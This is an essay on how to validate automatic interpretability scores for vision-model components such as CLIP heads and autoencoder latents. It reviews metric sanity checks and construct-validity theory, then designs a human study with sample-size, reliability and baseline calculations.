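A score can also be low because the scoring procedure can't express the concept. The concept may be missing from the CCS's phrase pool or from a set of annotated outlines, or the captions may leave it out. In Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure, the captioning model describes only the texture, shapes and colours in each of an image's 16 patches. For a latent that represents kitchens, the language model might receive a list of metal surfaces, white rectangles and straight lines. Most of the resulting explanations used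 rather generic words, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may not be due to the latent itself.

Shuffling the captions among the patches, as a control, lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01. The captions therefore carry useful information, but they may still leave out what a particular latent responds to. To check, a researcher could let people name the latent in their own words, add those names to the phrases or captions, and calculate the score again. A large rise would mean that the original vocabulary had kept the score low.

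The third case is a component with two clear meanings. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to cars and to cats can predict its behaviour well, but the neuron will get a low score on any measure that compares all its images with each other. One could divide the images that activate the neuron into two groups by similarity and score each group separately. Splitting raises the similarity within almost any set, so random sets of images should be split and scored the same way for comparison. If the neuron's two groups are far more uniform than the random ones, people can probably name both, though a neuron with 20 such groups would be much harder to keep in mind.

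### Removing and adding concept labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, studies some of these errors more systematically. It puts 19 existing methods for evaluating text descriptions into a common framework. Each component has two vectors with one entry per probe image. The activation vector *a* contains the component's responses, and the concept vector *c* records how much the described concept is present, for example as the share of raters who see it. An evaluation is a function of *a* and *c*.

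Evaluations differ in this function, in the source of the concept labels, in whether they compare whole images or smaller parts, and in the probe set. If both vectors contain only zeros and ones, three common functions are

recall = (*a* · *c*) / |*a*|

precision = (*a* · *c*) / |*c*|

overlap = (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| + |*c*| − *a* · *c*)

where |*a*| is the number of activating images and |*c*| is the number that show the concept. Recall is the share of activating images that the description covers. It is what researchers measure when they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether a label fits them. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the component.

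Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks that start with a correct description and make it worse. A good metric should then give a lower score. The missing labels test removes each positive concept label with probability one half, as if the description had become too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by marking random images as positive, as if the description had become too broad.

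For example, suppose a latent activates on 50 out of 50,000 images, and its description fits exactly those 50.

| Metric | Correct description | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't change when the description becomes too broad, and precision doesn't change when it becomes too narrow. Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because few images activate the latent or show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this imbalance caused most failures. Many metrics work well for common concepts but don't detect errors for rare ones.

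The two tests covered vision and language models and measured how often a metric's score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests, and also in simulations with ideal neurons. A separate experiment used neurons with known correct labels to check whether each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. The last column of the table gives the result, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.

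| Metric | Falls when labels are removed | Falls when labels are added | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation, half top and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
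| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Of the 18 metrics, only the last four in the table and the F1 score passed. F1 always ranks descriptions in the same order as overlap. Two others had mixed results, and the remaining 11 failed. The results were similar when the researchers replaced random labels with real subclasses and superclasses, such as a breed for "dog" or the reverse.

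The two versions of correlation differ only in how they sample images. Taking half the sample from the top images makes the metric behave more like recall, because few of the remaining images can show that a description is too broad. Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure also uses half top images and half random ones, but it makes estimates for single patches. This should reduce the problem, since parts of the top images don't activate the latent.

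Tests with generated images have the opposite weakness. If a researcher compares generated pictures of dogs with ordinary photographs, the photographs count as negatives even when some show dogs. The concept vector is therefore missing some positive labels, and such tests tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a metric is good. Cosine similarity passes, but its ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the averages first. The ranking results come mostly from final-layer neurons, which may differ from the hidden components that researchers want to explain.

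### From descriptions to consistency

The CCS behaves much like recall because it counts how many of a head's phrases the label covers but doesn't penalise a label that also covers other heads' phrases. Making the label broader can raise the score but should never lower it, so the CCS would fail the extra labels test. This is how labels such as "Descriptive" can get a 5.

Image-based scores have no description to broaden or narrow, but a researcher can change the set of images instead. Suppose a latent activates equally strongly on 100 similar images, and the researcher adds 100 random images that activate it just as strongly. About a quarter of the pairs now consist of two original images. If the other pairs have a similarity of 0, the monosemanticity score falls to about a quarter of its original value, as it should. But if the added images activate the latent slightly less than the originals,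 a score based on the top five images won't change.

The missing labels test doesn't carry over from description metrics, which measure whether a phrase covers the right images, to consistency scores, which measure how alike the images are. If a latent for cats stops responding to every cat that isn't black, the description "cats" becomes less accurate, but the latent's images are at least as consistent as before, so its consistency score shouldn't fall. The framework also accepts combined descriptions such as "water or river", so a neuron for cars and cats could have a perfect description and a poor consistency score.

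The framework also raises a problem for human tests, because Oikarinen and colleagues class the forced-choice task as close to AUC, which failed the extra labels test. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, but a participant thinks it responds to all animals. The participant will choose correctly unless the weak image shows another animal. If that happens in a tenth of the trials and the participant then guesses, accuracy is still 95%. A high correlation between an automatic score and forced-choice results therefore doesn't show that people know how broad a component's concept is.

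A researcher can apply the same tests to an attention head after choosing a direction in its output, but the result describes only that direction.

### When a flawed score can still rank components

A score can be an inaccurate measure of how interpretable components are and still rank them usefully. If a flaw adds about the same amount to every score, as a similarity model's baseline does, the ranking barely changes.

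Random errors also do limited harm when a researcher only wants a shortlist. Suppose automatic and human scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. The 1% of components with the highest automatic scores would then have human scores averaging about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.1 if the correlation were 0.8. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the automatic score would save time in a search for clear examples, but the researcher would still need to test any claim about an individual component.

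Something similar happens with the description metrics. Precision failed the missing labels test but ranked correct labels almost as well as overlap did (0.80 versus 0.81). Most of the incorrect labels were presumably for unrelated things, which are easy to rule out using precision. Precision would be much less useful for choosing between "pet" and "dog".

The score differences also have to be large enough, and how large depends on the similarity model. In Pach and colleagues' study, when DINOv2 was used to measure similarity, people agreed with the monosemanticity score on 66% of the pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2. With CLIP, they agreed on 81% of such pairs, probably because CLIP's scores cover a narrower range.

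A ranking is most trustworthy when it compares components of the same type, scored on the same images, that nobody has trained to score well. It can fail badly when a flaw in the score affects one type more than another. Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of autoencoder in nine combinations of image model and dataset. The monosemanticity score ranked the matching-pursuit type last in all nine, while their own caption-based score ranked it first in six and never last. Across all 27 autoencoders, the averages of the two scores have a correlation of about −0.33, so the scores would often rank a pair of autoencoders in opposite orders.

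The user study gives the caption-based score some support, but not enough to settle the disagreement. The language model's results correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), based on 14 images and two latents. Both latents came from matching-pursuit autoencoders, so the study can't show whether people find that type easier to understand than the other two.

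## Designing a study that could validate a score

Researchers could test whether people understand CLIP heads with a high CCS better than heads with a low one, starting with ViT-L-14, the large CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data. It has 64 scored heads, few enough to test them all with people, and their scores cover the whole range from 0 to 5.

### Stating the claim and the use

"The CCS measures interpretability" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify what people should be able to do. A testable claim is that people predict a head's behaviour more accurately when its CCS is higher. Researchers should write down such a claim before they collect any data, together with the use they have in mind, because the uses need different evidence:

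- To rank models, a researcher needs only the average scores to be right.
- To pick heads for inspection, a researcher needs a shortlist with more understandable heads than a random sample would contain.
- To vouch for one head, a researcher relies on its score without further checks, for example when claiming that a model recognises places through a head labelled "Locations". A single wrong score then leads to a wrong claim.

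In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) make the same point about tests of personality and ability: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They ask for separate evidence for each type of inference.

### Fixing the human measure in advance

The human measure needs to suit a head's vector output, and it should not use the phrases behind the CCS. If participants read those phrases, the score and the human test would share their material, and any quirk in the wording could affect both. The task of choosing which of two photographs is closer to a reference in the head's output avoids this. It could work as follows:

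1. A participant studies six solved examples for a head.
2. The participant then sees three new photographs and makes the same choice without help.
3. Another participant answers the same new question after studying examples from a different head.
4. The head's human score is the accuracy with its own examples minus the accuracy with the other head's examples.

The subtraction removes whatever people can achieve just by noticing that photographs look generally alike. Participants shouldn't know which examples come from the right head, and they shouldn't get feedback, because it could teach them the answers in another way.

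The number of answers depends on how precise the human scores need to be. Suppose accuracy is about 75% with the right examples and 50% with the wrong ones, and the true human scores of the heads have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation of the measurement error must be 5 points. That requires about 175 answers per head in each condition, or 22,400 answers in total. If each person answers 40 questions, each about a different head, the study needs 560 people. At 12.5 cents an answer, the rate implied by Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate for GoogLeNet, the answers would cost about $2,800, not counting rejected ones.

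Those answers should cover many different photographs. If questions about the same head vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of questions alone adds an error of about 9 points to a score based on only five. A program can generate the questions, so each head can have 175 different ones, each answered once per condition.

Researchers should also decide in advance how hard the questions will be. The components that people find easy can change with the difficulty of the task, so trying several levels and reporting the one that best matched the CCS would make the score look better than it is. Researchers can use a pilot with heads from another model to set the difficulty, the rules for excluding careless participants and the main analysis before the real study begins.

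### Choosing heads, raters and images

With only 64 heads, the study can include all of them. Madasu and colleagues published lists that show how the scores are distributed across the four layers, the last of which is layer 23.

| Layer | Score 0 or 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 2 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 22 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 23 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

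A study that compared only the high and low groups would leave out 37 of the 64 heads, including most of those in the last layer. It would also exaggerate the correlation, as any comparison of extremes does. For a model with thousands of components, a researcher could sample equal numbers from each score level and weight the results by how common each level is.

The people who judge the heads should come from outside the project and should not know the scores. The published check of the CCS used a single rater, so it could not show how much raters differ. With many raters, a researcher can split them at random into two halves, calculate each head's human score in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation gives the reliability of scores from half the raters, and a standard formula converts it to the reliability of scores from all of them.

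The human test must also use images other than the probe images, because TEXTSPAN chooses phrases that fit a head's output on those. Some of the test images should come from a different collection, because a head may behave as its phrases suggest on ImageNet but differently on street scenes or medical images.

A second human measure makes the result less dependent on a single task. Participants could name each head after studying its examples, or read the head's concept label and choose the photographs that fit it. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly used SigLIP to find useful photographs for this label test, but SigLIP might share CLIP's mistakes. They also tried sampling images by activation alone, with probability proportional to the squared difference between an image's activation and the average. This was less efficient than their SigLIP method but much better than random sampling, and it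 keeps related models out of a study about CLIP. For a head, activation would be measured along a chosen direction.

### Repeating the score

The CCS needs its own reliability estimate. Each step of the procedure involves a choice, so researchers should change one choice at a time and correlate the new scores with the old ones.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a low correlation would mean |
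|---|---|---|
| The three judges | Phrases and labels | The verdicts depend on the choice of language models |
| The model that writes the labels | Phrases and judges | Several labels are plausible, and they get different scores |
| The phrase pool | Probe images, labelling model and judges | The score depends on the vocabulary |
| The probe images | Phrase pool, labelling model and judges | The descriptions depend on the photographs |

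Changing only the judges will probably give the highest correlation but the least informative one. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a scale that runs from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, to validity, which is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two panels of language models that read the same phrases is near the reliability end, and reporting only that agreement would leave out the uncertainty that comes from the pool and the images. The best correlation to use in the correction below is the one between two versions that differ in all four choices.

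If this figure is low, averaging helps. When two versions correlate at *r*, the average of *k* versions has a reliability of

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and four versions, this is 0.8. But a study that used the average would validate the average, not the single-run CCS that others have published.

### Predicting the pattern of correlations

A correlation with one human test can't settle what the CCS measures, because no single test captures everything that people mean by interpretability. Cronbach and Meehl use the term construct validity for measures of a quality, such as anxiety, for which no available criterion is fully adequate. To assess construct validity, researchers state how the quality should relate to other things they can observe, then check whether the measure has those relations. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network.

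They illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after hearing that they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only anxiety explains this pattern. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the advice to quantify construct validity in this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

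Campbell and Fiske distinguish convergent evidence, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same quality, from discriminant evidence, which is a low correlation between measures of qualities that are supposed to differ. They describe a test of social intelligence that lacked both. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

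The CCS could fail in the same way. If it correlated at 0.4 with people's understanding of heads and at 0.6 with the effect of removing them, it would be a better measure of causal importance than of interpretability. It might also track layer depth or sparsity by accident. A head is sparse, in this sense, if its output is close to its average for most images and far from it for only a few.

The table shows the correlations to expect if the CCS tracks only one of the four properties and the properties are unrelated to each other. "Near 0" means between about −0.25 and 0.25, the range where 95% of correlations would fall by chance with 64 heads. "High" means at least 0.45, because measurement error might reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to that level.

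| Correlation of the CCS with | If it tracks interpretability | If it tracks causal importance | If it tracks layer depth | If it tracks sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score from the prediction test | High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Agreement between people's names for the head | High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Effect of replacing the head's output with its average | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Near 0 |
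| Layer number | Near 0 | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |
| Sparsity of the head's output | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | High |

In practice, the properties may well be related. In the two CLIP models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, units in later layers were easier to interpret, so a score that tracks interpretability might also correlate with layer number. Researchers can then calculate how strongly the CCS and the human score are related after removing what each shares with a third property *z*:

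*r*(CCS, human | *z*) = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ *r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the CCS and the human score, *r*₂ is the correlation between the CCS and *z*, and *r*₃ is the correlation between the human score and *z*. Suppose *r*₁ is 0.5 and *z* is causal importance. If *r*₂ and *r*₃ are both 0.3, the result is 0.45, so importance explains little of the relationship. If both are 0.6, the result is 0.22, which is not clearly above 0 with 64 heads.

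This calculation works only if the study measures importance well. A noisy measure correlates weakly with everything, so it can make the CCS seem distinct from importance when it isn't. Measuring the importance of single heads is hard in a large model. Removing all 16 top-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-L-14 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.6 percentage points, an average of 0.16 points per head, or about 16 images in a test set of 10,000. A better measure would be how much removing a head reduces the match between each photograph and the sentence for its correct class, since this can change even when the model's answer doesn't. The researchers should calculate it on two separate halves of the photographs to check its reliability.

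Bocini's thesis shows how little such comparisons establish with a small sample. Among his ten neurons, causal impact had a correlation of −0.20 with how often people recognised the intended concept. The 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.49, so ten neurons are too few to tell whether importance and recognisability are separate. Publishing the values for every component also lets readers check a study's results. The thesis reports a rank correlation of −0.76 between causal impact and robustness, but the values printed for the ten neurons give a correlation of about 0.02.

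### Sample size and measurement error

To calculate the 95% interval for a correlation *r*, we transform it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of heads, and convert the two results back to correlations. The table shows the intervals for an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Heads tested | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a large model | 16 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
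| One large model | 64 | 0.29 to 0.66 |
| Both large models | 128 | 0.36 to 0.62 |
| All six models | 320 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

So 64 heads are enough to show that a relationship exists, but they leave open whether it is weak or fairly strong.

Measurement error also lowers the correlation. Campbell and Fiske note that one has to judge any such correlation in the light of the reliability of both measures. The standard formula is

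observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the CCS × reliability of the human score)

If the CCS has a reliability of 0.7 and the human score has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 between them appears as 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.45. A study of 64 heads has about a 97% chance of finding that such a correlation differs from 0, but only about a 28% chance of getting a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.3.

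Dividing the observed 0.45 by √0.56 recovers the 0.6, which is how closely consistency and interpretability would agree if both measures were free of error. But someone who uses the CCS has to work with its errors, so they should correct only for noise in the human scores, which gives 0.45 / √0.8 ≈ 0.50. Correction doesn't make the study more precise. The interval around 0.45 runs from 0.23 to 0.63, and the full correction widens it to 0.31 to 0.84, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities themselves.

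A correlation is easier to judge when one converts it into the chance of ordering two heads correctly. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the head with the higher automatic score also has the higher human score is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

A correlation of 0.5 gives a 67% chance and 0.8 gives about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The interval from 0.29 to 0.66 corresponds to a 59% to 73% chance.

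The CCS will do somewhat worse because it has only six values. The 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, and 358 of these (18%) have equal scores, including all 120 pairs among the heads that score 5. If the CCS ordered 70% of the other pairs correctly and ties were broken at random, it would order 66% of all pairs correctly. Even if the CCS never put two heads in the wrong order, ties would lower the highest possible Spearman's correlation only slightly, to 0.98, but would limit the usual version of Kendall's correlation to 0.91.

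Counting every positive verdict would give a finer score and break many of the ties. Each head gets 15 verdicts, from three judges on five phrases, so the score would have 16 possible values instead of six. Researchers could include this version in the study as long as they plan it from the start and report it separately.

These calculations treat the 64 heads as independent, but many of them probably do similar things. At least 13 are labelled "Locations", nine with a score of 5 and four with a score of 3. If people find places easy to recognise, all 13 will tend to have high human scores, and the calculations will count them as 13 pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. As a rough illustration, suppose the heads form 16 groups of four, and heads in the same group correlate at 0.5 on both the CCS and the human score. The 64 heads then provide about as much information as 64 / (1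 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 37 independent ones, and the interval around 0.5 widens to between 0.21 and 0.71. Researchers can estimate the real effect by resampling whole groups of similar heads instead of single heads.

### Baselines, layers and new models

Even a solid correlation with human scores would not justify the CCS if something simpler did equally well. Suitable baselines include:

- the layer number
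- the average size of the head's output
- the share of the output's variation that the first five phrases explain
- the average similarity between the text vectors of the five phrases, which needs no language-model judges
- the narrowness of the label, measured by how rarely it fits the phrases of other heads

Differences between the CCS and baselines may be hard to detect. Suppose the CCS correlates at 0.5 with the human score, a baseline correlates at 0.4, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. With 64 heads, this difference could easily be due to chance. It would be statistically significant only with about 290 heads, nearly all those in the six models. With 64 heads, the difference would be significant only if the baseline's correlation with the human score were about 0.27 or less.

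Layers need a separate check, because the two scores can correlate across the whole model without being related within any layer. Suppose differences between layers account for half of the variation in both the CCS and the human score, and both scores rise from layer to layer in the same way. The overall correlation would be 0.5 even if the CCS were useless for comparing two heads in the same layer. Researchers can subtract each layer's average from both scores and correlate what is left. This uses all 64 heads, so the interval stays nearly as narrow as before (0.28 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.5). Separate correlations for each layer would be much too imprecise.

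The last check is to repeat the same procedure on a new model. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend dividing data according to the intended use, because a measure meant for new models needs a different test from one meant for a single model. The large LAION model is a natural choice for the CCS, since it also has 64 scored heads. However, its scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 compared with 1.5 in the OpenAI model. This smaller spread alone would reduce a correlation of 0.5 in the OpenAI model to about 0.41 in the LAION model. The researchers should allow for this before concluding that the score transfers badly.

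### Interpreting a negative result

A low correlation between the CCS and the human score could have any of the three explanations that Cronbach and Meehl list. The measure may not capture the quality, in this case because the judges scored the phrases badly. The theory behind the prediction may be wrong, in that consistent phrases may not go with understandable behaviour even if the scores are accurate. Or the experiment may have been a poor test because the photograph test was too hard.

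Artificial heads can help rule out the possibility that the test was too hard. A researcher could build one whose output depends only on a photograph's average colour and include it among the real heads. If people can't learn to predict even this head's output, the test has failed and its result is not evidence about the CCS. Heads made from random projections would be a corresponding control for the CCS itself.

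After a disappointing result, researchers might revise the score, for instance by dropping the heads with broad labels. This could be a real improvement, but Cronbach and Meehl insist that any rescoring requires new data. With enough adjustments, almost any score can fit the 64 heads that suggested them. Researchers should therefore test a revised CCS on heads from a model they did not use in revising it.

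The human test need not always be the standard. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It later replaced that sense as the standard because its readings were more regular and fitted the theory of heat. An automatic score would also have to agree with people first, but it could in principle replace the human test if it then predicted many kinds of human performance better than any single human test does.

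### Evidence needed for each use

Testing whether a score can rank models requires human scores for many models, because each model supplies only one pair of averages. Across the six CLIP models, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.98. With 16 models, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.93.

When the CCS is used to pick heads, it should be judged by how many good heads it puts on the shortlist. The 16 heads with a CCS of 5 are a quarter of the model's heads. If the CCS correlated at 0.5 with the human score, about 76% of the top quarter, or 12 of the 16, would be above the median human score. At a correlation of 0.8, about 93% would be. Sixteen heads picked at random would include 12 or more above the median only about 2% of the time.

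To vouch for a single head based on its score, researchers need to know how often heads with that score fail. A head can reasonably be counted as failing if its human score is below 10 points, which is twice the measurement error. If none of the 16 top heads failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%, researchers would need to test 59 heads with a score of 5 and find no failures. The six models have 79 such heads, so this is possible, but with little margin.

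The thresholds in the table are suggestions. Researchers could reasonably choose others, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

| Use | Result that supports it | Result that limits it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | CCS and human averages agree across at least 16 models, and other phrase pools give nearly the same order | They agree only among models of similar size or training data | The averages are unrelated, or a new phrase pool reorders the models |
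| Picking heads to inspect | At least 12 of the 16 top heads are above the human median, clearly more than for the best baseline, and the result holds in a new model | The advantage exists only in some layers or for narrow labels | The top heads are no better than random heads or a baseline's choices |
| Vouching for one head | None of at least 59 heads with a score of 5 fails the human test, including heads from a new model | Failures are absent only for certain labels, such as colours or letters | Several heads with a score of 5 fail |

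For a single head, testing people directly will usually be the better choice. It takes 350 answers, costs about $44 and gives the head's human score to within about 10 percentage points. With the spread of human scores assumed earlier, a prediction from the CCS would be off by up to 17 points if the CCS had a correlation of 0.5 with the true human scores, and by up to 12 points if the correlation were 0.8. The correlation would need to be about 0.87 to match the precision of the direct test.
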